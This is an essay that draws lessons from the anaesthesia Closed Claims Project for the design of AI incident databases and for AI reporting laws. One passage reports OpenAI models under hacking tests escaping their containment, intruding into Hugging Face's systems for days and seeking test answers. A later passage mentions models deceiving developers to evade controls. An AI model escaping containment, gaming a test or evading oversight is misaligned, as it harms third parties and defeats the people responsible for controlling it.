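# What the Closed-Claims Study of Anaesthesia Injuries Suggests for Databases of AI Harms

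## Malpractice claims, anaesthesia monitors and AI incident databases

The Closed Claims Project is a database of injuries to patients under anaesthesia in the United States, compiled from finished malpractice claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began it in the mid-1980s. Practising anaesthetists visited insurance companies, read the papers on each claim, coded the injury on a standard form and gave an opinion on whether a monitoring device would have prevented it. Two such devices, the pulse oximeter and the capnometer, were just coming into general use.

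Databases of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are much younger. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recounts starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, with aviation and nuclear power as the models. Anaesthesia is a less familiar precedent. Its reviewers examined past injuries case by case and asked what known measure would have prevented each one.

### Malpractice claims and their files

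A malpractice claim is a demand for compensation for an injury that the patient blames on poor care. An American claimant must establish duty, breach, causation and damages (LSU Law Center, *Medical Malpractice Claims*). Duty means a legal relationship existed between doctor and patient. Breach means the doctor fell below the standard of care, which *Medical Malpractice* (Pope, 2025) describes as the care that similar professionals would ordinarily provide in similar circumstances. Causation means the breach produced the injury, and damages are the injury's value in money.

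Suppose a patient comes in for a hernia repair and wakes with brain damage. Nobody will dispute that the anaesthetist owed the patient a duty of care. The two sides will argue over whether a careful anaesthetist would have noticed the lack of oxygen sooner, and whether that or something else, such as an unrelated stroke, caused the damage. If the patient loses on either point, the claim fails, however bad the injury.

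Malpractice law judges care by the standard at the time of the injury. A patient injured in 1980 could hardly show a breach by pointing out that nobody had used a pulse oximeter, because few anaesthetists had one. The ASA's reviewers, however, also judged whether monitors available at the time of the review would have prevented the injury, even if they had not been available when it happened (Ward, 1986, *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*). A reviewer could therefore conclude that an injury was preventable even though the care had been adequate.

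A claim closes when the patient drops it, the two sides settle or a court decides it. Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, put the usual gap between an injury and its arrival in the database at about five years. By then the insurer's file typically holds the hospital and anaesthesia records, narrative statements by the staff involved, expert and peer reviews, summaries of depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial), reports on the outcome, and the cost of the settlement or jury award. Insurers gather this material to resolve a dispute, not to study safety, and Cheney warned that the documents may conflict or leave things out. Still, a claim file can contain accounts of the same event from people with opposed interests, which a hospital chart lacks.

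### How the Closed Claims Project began

In the early 1980s, liability insurance premiums were soaring for American doctors, and anaesthetists looked like especially bad risks. By Cheney's figures, they were 3% of insured physicians but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injury. Ellison Pierce, the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), started several safety programmes in 1984, including the Closed Claims Project. Part of the reasoning was financial, since fewer injuries should lead to fewer claims and therefore lower premiums.

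Nobody had a good national picture of how anaesthesia injured people. Severe injuries were too rare to study at any one hospital, and hard to study even across several. Cheney reports that a later registry of cardiac arrests in anaesthetised children received nearly 300 cases from 63 institutions, out of more than a million anaesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000. At that rate, a hospital that anaesthetised 5,000 children a year would see one or two arrests, quite possibly from different causes. An insurer's archive brought together cases from many hospitals, and the investigations had already been done.

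The first 900 claims included 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had stopped suddenly during surgery under spinal anaesthesia. Staff had managed the arrests appropriately, yet six of the patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. A hospital that saw one such case would probably have put it down to bad luck. Pooling the claims let the project's investigators compare all 14 and propose that chest compressions were not getting enough blood to the brain while the spinal block was in force. As a remedy, they proposed giving adrenaline early. Later reports by other doctors confirmed how suddenly the heart slows in these patients and that early drug treatment works.

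According to Ward, a lawyer friend of Richard Solazzi, then a trainee anaesthetist at the University of Washington, suggested that insurance companies must hold considerable data on anaesthetic malpractice. Solazzi and Ward went through a decade of one insurer's files for Washington State, along with records from a medical examiner and two hospital systems. Pierce, who was editing a book on anaesthesia mishaps, included their results, which prompted officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists to attempt a national survey. The society's committee on professional liability, under Frederick Cheney, took on the work. Reviewers had read 432 files by March 1986, and by 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations. The project still exists and has been under the Anesthesia Quality Institute since 2019 (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2024).

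### What the two monitors measure

Patients under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe for themselves, because the drugs suppress breathing or paralyse the muscles that do it. The anaesthetist then passes a tube through the mouth into the trachea (the windpipe), and a ventilator or a hand-squeezed bag pushes gas containing oxygen through it into the lungs. The oesophagus lies directly behind the trachea, and if the tube goes into it by mistake, the gas goes to the stomach. Ventilation can also fail when the tube is in the right place, for instance if a hose comes loose or the tube kinks. Once the blood runs out of oxygen, brain damage follows within minutes.

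Before the monitors, anaesthetists relied largely on their senses. They watched the chest rise, listened to both sides of it with a stethoscope, felt the pulse and looked at the colour of the skin. All of these signs can mislead. Gas entering the stomach can move the chest and sound like breath, and a patient who has breathed pure oxygen beforehand, as is usual, may keep a good colour for several minutes with no ventilation at all. Among the first 432 claims, Ward counted 29 patients who died or suffered brain damage after a tube in the oesophagus went unrecognised. In 18 of those cases someone had listened to both sides of the chest. (This doesn't tell us how often listening fails, since patients whom a stethoscope saved had no injury to claim for. It does show that anaesthetists could carry out the usual check and still lose the patient.)

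A pulse oximeter estimates how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood, the protein that carries oxygen, is actually carrying it. A clip on a finger or ear shines red and infrared light through the skin. Haemoglobin loaded with oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than haemoglobin without it. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but their share is nearly constant, while the arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the device works from the part of the signal that pulses. It calculates

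R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

and converts R to a percentage by means of a table that the manufacturer has built from blood samples of volunteers. An R of 1 corresponds to a saturation of about 85%, which is dangerously low on its way down. Healthy people read above about 95%, with an R near one half.

A capnometer measures carbon dioxide in the gas the patient breathes out, usually by how much infrared light the gas absorbs. The body constantly produces carbon dioxide and removes it through the lungs, so gas from working lungs contains about 5% carbon dioxide, while fresh air contains almost none. If the breathing tube is in the oesophagus, the reading is close to zero, though leftover gas from the stomach may raise it for the first few breaths. A loose hose or a stopped ventilator also makes the reading disappear.

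The capnometer reveals a misplaced tube within a few breaths, whereas the oximeter may read normally until the patient's store of oxygen runs down. Of the two, however, only the oximeter gives a warning if the ventilator is delivering gas without enough oxygen in it. Either device helps only if someone notices the reading, believes it and acts, so a judgement that a monitor would have prevented an injury always assumes that the anaesthetist would have used it properly.

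### AI incidents and the databases that collect them

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define one as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. As a rough test of whether a system is implicated, the database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Of the four elements of a malpractice claim, an AI incident needs only a harm (or near harm) and a causal link. Nobody has to show a duty or a breach, and under the guide, implicating a system does not mean its developer acted unlawfully.

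The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a narrower definition. Under its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" must lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment.

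The OECD and the AI Incident Database differ mainly in how they treat near misses. The OECD puts them in a separate class, "AI hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. This class is wide enough that the monitor run by the OECD (2025) includes a news article about experts' proposals for human control of AI in nuclear command, although nothing had gone wrong. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

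This exclusion matters to anyone who wants to learn about safeguards from the database, because a built-in safeguard that works tends to leave no case there. Insurers' files omit such successes too, since an anaesthetist who spotted a misplaced tube in time generated no claim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsettled questions. It also quotes a third definition, from the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, which covers potentially harmful events only if they become public.

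The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, with Sean McGregor as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers May to July 2026, describes incidents numbered up to 1618. An expert group convened by the OECD develops the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort articles from a news feed, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. A notice on the blog beSpacific names Charlie Pownall as its founder. AIAAIC describes itself as independent of government and industry in the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of tools.

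All three depend mainly on news and other public reports. Companies have better information but little reason to share it, since, as McGregor points out, a written record of harm can be used against them in court. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The individual records are also less detailed than a claim file. An entry in the AI Incident Database is usually a description of about 500 characters with its source documents attached. Those can include court filings and regulators' findings, but the editors do not independently decide whether every allegation is true.

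People already use these records to look ahead. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes software that compares the intended use of a company's AI system with the intended uses behind past incidents, so that the company learns when something similar has gone wrong before. The company may still not learn what would have prevented the earlier incident. In one case from Atherton's list, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion in April 2026 that contained AI-generated legal errors. A safeguard here means any measure that could reveal or stop an AI failure before it does harm, and one known safeguard is to look up every authority in a document before filing it. Whether that would have caught these errors depends on what they were and what the firm had already checked. ASA reviewers faced a similar question when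 they considered whether a pulse oximeter would have prevented the injury in a claim file. Can reviewers of finished AI harm cases show which known safeguards would have prevented the harm?

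## What reviewers of anaesthesia claims found to be preventable

*Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989) reports how often the ASA's reviewers thought a monitor would have prevented the injury. They thought so in a little under a third of cases, including many of the worst injuries.

### The 1989 study of monitors

The reviewers examined 1,175 closed claims from 17 insurance companies, filed between 1974 and 1988. Many of the injuries therefore happened before pulse oximeters and capnometers came into general use. For each claim, the reviewer judged whether proper use of additional monitoring devices would have prevented the bad outcome and, if so, named the devices. These could include devices that had become available since the injury.

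Anaesthetists do not always use monitors properly. Cheney later looked at 100 claims in which patients were harmed although an oximeter was in use. *Pulse oximetry and capnography in anaesthetic practice* (Duncan and Cohen, 1991) reports that Cheney suggested patients were still at risk if staff failed to respond to the signal or did not continue monitoring into the recovery period. An estimate that assumes proper use will probably overstate how much harm the monitors prevent in practice.

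Reviewers had enough information to judge 1,097 of the claims. They called about 346 of those injuries (31.5%) preventable. Pulse oximetry and capnometry together could have prevented about 321 of the preventable injuries (93%), or 29% of the 1,097 claims.

The 78 claims that reviewers could not judge make little difference to the preventable share, which is 29% of all 1,175 claims if monitors would have helped in none of the 78 and 36% if they would have helped in all of them. This range does not account for mistaken judgements, which are a real worry. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports that Cheney told a 1992 meeting that reviewers agreed poorly on individual cases when asked about monitors.

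The 93% is easy to misread as a share of all injuries. The reviewers thought that about 751 of the 1,097 injuries, more than two-thirds, would have happened even with every available monitor in place. Even careful writers have slightly overstated the preventable share. *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications* (1990), a list of the project's papers that Cheney supplied to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, gives it as "about one-third", and Duncan and Cohen give it as "over one-third". Neither figure supports the idea that monitoring could have prevented most anaesthesia injuries.

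Tinker and colleagues asked only about monitoring devices, so their review did not show that the other 751 injuries were unavoidable. If an anaesthetist overlooked a known drug allergy and the patient reacted too violently for any monitor to give a useful warning, a reviewer would have to answer "no" to the question about monitors, even though reading the notes would have prevented the injury. The ASA's reviewers did consider some such remedies separately. Ward mentions a question about whether a better evaluation before the anaesthetic would probably have prevented the complication.

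Some injuries had no known remedy. By 1990 the database held 1,541 claims, and according to Cheney's list, 227 of them (15%) concerned nerve damage, often with no clear mechanism. The most common kind affected the ulnar nerve, which runs past the elbow to the hand. Padding and positioning are meant to keep pressure off the arm while the patient is unconscious, but Cheney later wrote that most injuries to this nerve, and to the nerves of the shoulder, seem to occur in patients whom staff had positioned and padded adequately. The injuries that monitors would not have prevented therefore included some with a well-known remedy and some with none.

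Duncan and Cohen objected that it was impossible to say whether greater vigilance would have had the same effect as the monitors in the 346 preventable injuries. For example, a capnometer would have revealed a breathing tube in the oesophagus, but a second look down the throat might have done so too. A reviewer's "yes" means that the device would have been enough to prevent the injury, not that it was the only or cheapest way to prevent it.

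### Severity and cost

The injuries that reviewers judged preventable were more severe than the others, so a simple count understates the harm they involved. Insurers grade injuries from 0 (no injury) to 9 (death). The median grade was 9 for the preventable injuries and 5 for the others, so at least half of the patients in the preventable group died. Settlements and court awards were 11 times as large in the preventable group.

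Ward had seen the same tendency in an early batch of 156 cases. Reviewers estimated that the two monitors, especially the oximeter, would have prevented 20% of the complications. Those cases accounted for $13 million of the $24 million insurers had paid (54%, though Ward called it "almost 60%"). Per case, the preventable complications cost nearly five times as much as the rest, but there were only about 31 of them, so a few large awards could have changed that ratio substantially.

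The main reason for the difference is probably physiological. Both devices warn of failures that starve the brain and heart of oxygen, but neither would have detected a pinched nerve or a chipped tooth. The reviewers may also have contributed to the difference. Caplan (1992) wrote in *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* that anaesthetists' judgements of claims were "strongly biased by outcome", and a reviewer who knows that the patient died may be more willing to believe that something would have prevented the death.

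Tinker and colleagues seem to have drawn too strong a conclusion from the severity scores. Preventable injuries were equally severe under general anaesthesia and under regional anaesthesia, which numbs part of the body and usually leaves the patient breathing unaided. Tinker and colleagues suggested that monitors might therefore be equally effective at preventing serious harm in both. But the scores cover only injuries that reviewers had already judged preventable. The scores could have been the same even if monitors could have prevented half of the injuries under general anaesthesia and only a tenth of those under regional anaesthesia.

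### Injuries from failed breathing

Monitors helped more with some kinds of failure than with others. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (Caplan, Posner and colleagues, 1990) examined 522 of the 1,541 claims then in the database (34%), in which the injury arose from a problem with breathing or the airway. This was the largest class of injury. The patient died or suffered brain damage in 85% of these cases, and the median payment was $200,000. Reviewers considered 72% of the outcomes preventable with better monitoring.

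That is more than double the figure for claims in general, but the two results are compatible. The 72% amounts to about 376 of the 522 respiratory injuries, or 24% of the whole database. If the 31.5% from 1989 still held for all 1,541 claims, monitoring could have prevented about 485 injuries, and only about 109 of those came from the 1,019 claims that were not respiratory. This calculation is rough, because reviewers could not judge every claim and "better monitoring" may cover more than "additional monitoring devices". Still, it suggests that the case for the two monitors rested mainly on respiratory injuries.

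| Group of claims | Number of claims | Share judged preventable by monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All claims that reviewers could judge (Tinker and colleagues) | 1,097 | 31.5% |
| Respiratory claims (Caplan, Posner and colleagues) | 522 | 72% |
| Difficult intubation only | 87 | 36% |
| Respiratory claims without difficult intubation | 435 | about 79% (calculated) |
| Non-respiratory claims | 1,019 | about 11% (rough estimate) |

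Three mechanisms accounted for 377 of the 522 respiratory claims. The largest group was "inadequate ventilation", with 196 claims (38%). Reviewers used this label when the patient had clearly not exchanged enough gas but they could not identify the exact cause. They judged the care substandard in 90% of these cases, the highest proportion of any group.

Reviewers could judge that a monitor would have prevented an injury of unknown cause because blood oxygen falls whether the hose has come loose, the tube has kinked or the patient has stopped breathing, and an oximeter shows the fall in each case. It is harder to know whether the anaesthetist would then have found and fixed the fault in time. Reviewers may also have chosen the label "inadequate ventilation" partly because monitors were missing. Cheney told the 1992 meeting that reviewers rarely gave it as the cause in the cases he had reviewed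 where an oximeter was in use. A record of oxygen saturation lets a reviewer confirm a breathing problem or rule it out. Some of the 196 patients may have had a heart problem that, without such a record, nobody could distinguish afterwards from a lung problem. Caplan, Posner and colleagues proposed that investigators start collecting data as soon as staff recognise that something has gone wrong.

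In another 94 claims (18%) the tube was in the oesophagus. Here the reviewers knew the cause, and they could often see why the anaesthetist had missed it. In 48% of the cases where the anaesthetist had recorded listening for breath sounds, the check led them to conclude wrongly that the tube was in the trachea. Ward's earlier count recorded only how often staff had made this check, not how often it misled them. A capnometer is close to an ideal safeguard against this error because it replaces a judgement about faint sounds with a measurement.

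Difficult intubation, in which the anaesthetist struggles to get the tube into the trachea, accounted for 87 claims (17%). Reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented the outcome in only 36% of them, probably because the anaesthetists already knew they were in trouble. An oximeter would have confirmed that the patient was running out of oxygen, but it would not have helped get air into the lungs. Such a patient needs someone with a different technique, or a plan made before the drugs were given. Cheney reports that the analysis of these claims led an ASA committee to recommend practice guidelines for managing difficult airways. Better monitoring may well prevent some AI failures but not others in the same way, since an alarm is of little use to someone who already knows that the system has gone wrong but cannot stop or correct it.

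The preventable share can be even higher in a narrower group of claims. *Characterization of respiratory compromise and the potential clinical utility of capnography* reports that Lee and colleagues reviewed claims involving depressed breathing after surgery and concluded that better monitoring could probably have prevented 97% of them. These percentages all measure roughly the same thing in anaesthesia claims, but they range from 31.5% to 97%, so anyone who quotes one has to say which claims it covers.

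### Sudden cardiac arrests under spinal anaesthesia

Reviewers could also find a pattern that their standard questions did not cover. The clearest example is the 14 sudden cardiac arrests during spinal anaesthesia among the first 900 claims. In spinal anaesthesia, the doctor injects a local anaesthetic into the fluid around the spinal cord, which numbs the lower body while the patient stays awake or lightly sedated. Caplan, Ward and colleagues (1988), whose paper Kimball Atwood summarised in *From the Literature*, called these arrests "sentinel events", meaning outcomes that should not happen under the prevailing conditions of care. They warned of an "almost irresistible tendency" to assume negligence after a catastrophe, and looked for features the cases shared.

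The timings made negligence look unlikely. On average, the first sign of trouble came only 1.6 minutes after staff last confirmed that the patient was breathing and had adequate circulation, and resuscitation began 1.6 minutes after that. The outcomes were still very poor. Caplan and colleagues write that only one of the eight survivors recovered enough to manage daily self-care alone.

Seven of the patients had been sedated until they seemed comfortably asleep and did not speak, and six of those seven turned blue before their hearts stopped. Caplan, Ward and colleagues suspected that these patients had been breathing too little and that nobody had noticed. They also found that staff gave two milder drugs, ephedrine and atropine, early on, but did not give adrenaline until about five minutes into resuscitation. A spinal anaesthetic blocks the nerves that keep blood vessels tight, so blood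 pools in the relaxed vessels and chest compressions have less of it to move. Adrenaline tightens the vessels again. The paper recommended using a pulse oximeter on sedated patients, giving adrenaline early, and giving a full resuscitation dose of it as soon as the heart stops.

Later research supported the advice on adrenaline better than the suspicion about breathing. Pollard (2001) wrote in a review, *Cardiac Arrests During Spinal Anesthesia*, that doctors now rarely attributed these arrests to depressed breathing. The evidence for a different cause came partly from experiments on healthy volunteers. In one, researchers gave eight volunteers epidural anaesthesia, a related technique, without a sedative. Two developed a slow pulse and low blood pressure as less blood filled the heart. Tilting them head down and giving fluid quickly reversed this. In another experiment, suction on the lower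 body drew blood away from the heart, and one volunteer's heart stopped abruptly. When too little blood returns to the heart, reflexes slow it and can stop it. The blue skin in the 1988 cases was a reasonable clue to a breathing problem, but failing circulation can also turn a patient blue. An oximeter might still have caught some cases in which breathing had failed. In the other cases, the reviewers had found a real pattern but probably misjudged its cause.

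By Pollard's figures, about one spinal anaesthetic in 1,000 led to a cardiac arrest, and up to a quarter of the arrests were fatal. A hospital that gave 500 spinal anaesthetics a year would have had an arrest every two years or so, and perhaps one death every eight years. Its staff would have known that arrests happened, but would have had too few disasters to compare.

A claims database, by contrast, contains few cases that ended well. By 2001 the anaesthesia database held 170 cardiac arrests under spinal or epidural anaesthesia, and almost 90% of those claims were for death or brain damage. Patients who recovered fully had little reason to sue, so reviewers could not check whether they had been treated differently. Pollard found such patients in hospital reports. One group reported three arrests in 10,080 spinal anaesthetics, none of which caused brain damage. It attributed this to vigilance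 and a readiness to move from atropine to ephedrine to adrenaline once the heart slowed. Across this report and two others, Pollard counted 20 successful resuscitations in which doctors had used atropine as the first treatment, usually with a drug that constricts the blood vessels. These reports describe how patients who recovered were treated, but they are not a controlled comparison.

### Voluntary reports from Australia

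Malpractice claims are an unusual sample, so it helps to check whether a different kind of source also supports using the oximeter and the capnometer. The Australian Incident Monitoring Study, which began in July 1988, collected voluntary reports from anaesthetists about anything that had killed or could have killed a patient. By 1992 it covered 80 hospitals, each with a coordinator who supplied forms and coached colleagues in filling them in. Cooper gives early results that William Runciman, one of the investigators, presented that year. In 40% of the events the patient was unharmed, and only 12% involved death, serious harm or a patient who was conscious during surgery. Most of these events would never have produced a malpractice claim.

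The Australian team went through the first 2,000 reports and found 1,256 (63%) that bore on the use of monitors under general anaesthesia. In 52% of those, a monitor had been the first thing to reveal the problem. The oximeter accounted for 27% of these detections and the capnometer for 24%, ahead of the electrocardiograph (19%) and blood pressure monitors (12%). The oximeter could have done better. Many models beep with each heartbeat, and the pitch drops as oxygen saturation falls, but some anaesthetists were listening to the electrocardiograph's unvarying beep instead. The team calculated that the oximeter would have made over 40% of the detections if everyone had relied on its tone. (Runciman's early results had the devices in the same order but gave the oximeter 70% of detections. That would be about 417 events in the first 1,500 reports, against about 176 in all 2,000, so the two counts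 cannot have measured the same thing.)

These detections actually happened, whereas the ASA's reviewers had to imagine that a monitor had been present. The Australian team then carried out a thought experiment closer to the American one. The team sorted the incidents into 60 clinical situations and asked which of 17 monitors, used alone, would reliably have detected each situation if nobody had intervened.

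| Monitors in use | Would have detected the incident | Would have done so before any risk of organ damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capnometer | 55% | 43% |
| Pulse oximeter | 82% | nearly 60% |
| Both | 88% | 65% |
| Both, plus blood pressure | 93% | 65% |
| All of these, plus oxygen analyser | 95% | 67% |

Each of the remaining monitors added less than half a percentage point. The right-hand column is the better comparison with the American results, because an alarm that sounds after the damage has begun may not prevent any harm. In that column, the figure for the oximeter and capnometer together is 65% of the relevant incidents, or about 41% of all 2,000 reports. The reviewers of American claims arrived at 29%. There is no reason to expect the two figures to match, since the first is a share of mostly harmless events and the second is a share of injuries that led to claims.

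The agreement about which devices matter most is more impressive, because it held across two countries and two quite different ways of collecting cases, and in Australia it rested partly on what monitors had detected. It is not fully independent confirmation, because the judgements in the thought experiment again came from experts, at a time when the profession already favoured both devices. Neither set of cases could show whether patients came to less harm once hospitals had the monitors.

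The reviewers' findings from the Australian reports also depended heavily on what they looked for. In *Human Failure*, Williamson, Webb and colleagues searched the same 2,000 reports for human errors rather than for useful monitors. The anaesthetists who sent in the reports had noted some element of human error in 83% of them, and errors from faulty knowledge contributed directly to about a quarter of the incidents. Someone who read only that analysis might well spend the money on training. A monitor can still help when an incident involves human error, because an oximeter responds to a fall in oxygen whatever mistake caused it.

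## Obtaining the cases

The ASA's reviewers could judge whether an oximeter would have helped only because insurers had already gathered charts, statements and expert opinions on each injury. For most AI harms, either nobody compiles such a file or outsiders cannot see it.

### How the project got into insurers' offices

Volunteers for the Closed Claims Project visited about 35 insurers and left the claim files there, taking away only a completed form and a short narrative of each case. The database record had no link back to its source.

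Because of this anonymity, a later researcher who wanted to know something the form did not cover, such as whether someone had silenced an alarm, had only the reviewer's narrative to consult. But a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained the database would have learned nothing about any particular defendant. That probably mattered a good deal to the insurers, whose files contained frank opinions from their own experts. The insurers also stood to gain if the research reduced injuries.

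Reviewers excluded claims for damaged teeth, a frequent and minor injury, and rejected about 27% of the available files for containing too little information. At that rate, a project that wants 1,000 usable cases has to open about 1,370 files. The rejected files were probably not a random sample, because insurers would have had little reason to investigate claims that patients dropped early.

Members of the American Society of Anesthesiologists still collect claims in much the same way, but few people can use the data. The society's *Exploratory Data Analysis Request Form* limits requests to members and people they mentor. They may use the data for purposes such as conference talks, book chapters and grant applications, but not commercially or to support litigation. The society is not currently granting requests for research data. The available claims run from 2005 to 2018, and an approved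 request takes an estimated 8 to 14 weeks.

An outsider rechecking the 1989 judgements about monitors would therefore have only the published papers to work from. An AI project that copied these rules would protect the companies that supplied its cases, but everyone else would have to take its findings largely on trust. The project could reduce this problem by publishing the anonymous narratives along with the totals.

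### Public reports of AI harm

Someone collecting AI harms can draw on public reports, on reports that companies must make to a government, or on lawsuits and insurance claims.

| Source | What a record usually contains | What is missing | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public reports | A description of the event and links to articles, sometimes court papers | Harms that nobody publicised; most technical detail | Days to months |
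| Mandatory reports | A company's own account, given to an authority | Harms below the legal threshold; harms the company did not notice | Hours to weeks for the authority, much longer for the public |
| Lawsuits and insurance claims | Evidence from both sides, expert opinions, the outcome and any payment | People who never claim; losses that nobody insured | Usually years |

Public reports are the easiest to get. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC follow the news and accept submissions from the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database ranks submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more reports.

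An event in July 2026 shows how quickly public reports can appear and how much they can leave out. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes what happened. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own AI models. OpenAI had been testing models for hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off. The models escaped through an unknown flaw in the containment software and searched for the test answers.

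So the public knew the rough cause within a week, but a reviewer would still struggle to say which safeguard would have prevented the intrusion. An alarm on outgoing traffic might have stopped it in the first minutes, but that depends on what the traffic looked like and whether anyone was watching. Hugging Face, the victim, asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done. An ASA reviewer would have expected to find such evidence in the file, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide the log by the time of Allen's paper.

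### Reports that the law requires

Governments can compel companies to report, and several have started to. Sidhu and colleagues set out the European, Californian and New York definitions, and CSIS describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Events that companies must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
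| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
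| Illinois | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | 72 hours | Signed in July 2026 |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training; anyone who has them can run the model. "Frontier" models are those trained with the most computing power.)

Article 73 would be the most useful of these laws for studying everyday harm, because a single death or serious injury triggers a report. It also requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in many medical devices. According to CSIS, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.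 Until then, Article 73 will probably yield few cases, if any.

The American state laws focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The AI-generated errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's escaped models might not qualify either. Nobody was hurt, so the only clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls. That clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test counts as one.

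An early version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopted California's definition, which at least covers some dangerous events that have not yet harmed anyone. Neither definition would cover many of the ordinary failures of chatbots, hiring tools or medical software.

The reports are short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. European authorities must also keep the information companies give them confidential. A researcher outside government may therefore learn how many reports were filed but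 be unable to judge any individual case. A public-records exemption doesn't necessarily protect a company in court, because a plaintiff may still be able to demand the company's own copy.

Companies can report only what they have noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A service outage is fairly easy to notice, but a customer who follows a chatbot's bad advice and comes to harm a month later may never tell the company.

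The United States has no general federal AI reporting law. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on June 18 as H.R. 9333, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, and its summary mentions common definitions and a national database. The bill covers vulnerabilities and failures as well as harms, so many of the programme's records might not involve an injured person.

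Other bills would make reporting compulsory. According to PYMNTS, the AI Incident Reporting Act would give AI companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. The office of Rep. Moran, who sponsored the bill, says companies could file a first report and add details later. This is sensible because the cause of a failure is seldom clear in the first week. In July, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader oversight bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), which went to committee. Their earlier discussion draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, possibly including the duties in Illinois and New York.

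By late September, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety measure before the November elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). H.R. 9333 and the other bills will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Anyone planning a database now should not count on federal reports.

### Lawsuits and insurance claims

The nearest equivalent of the ASA's source would be the files on AI lawsuits. Such lawsuits are increasing fast, though the published counts are hard to compare. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, found that American litigation over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, as quoted in the Royal Gazette. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), in Risk & Insurance, gives a total of more than 700 between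 2020 and 2025.

CSIS takes the 978% to be growth in the running total. That would mean about 65 lawsuits by the end of 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the count must use a broad definition of generative AI. The count comes from Testudo, which sells insurance against AI lawsuits and so benefits if the threat looks large. CSIS also cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone. The two counts clearly cover different things, but both more than doubled within a year.

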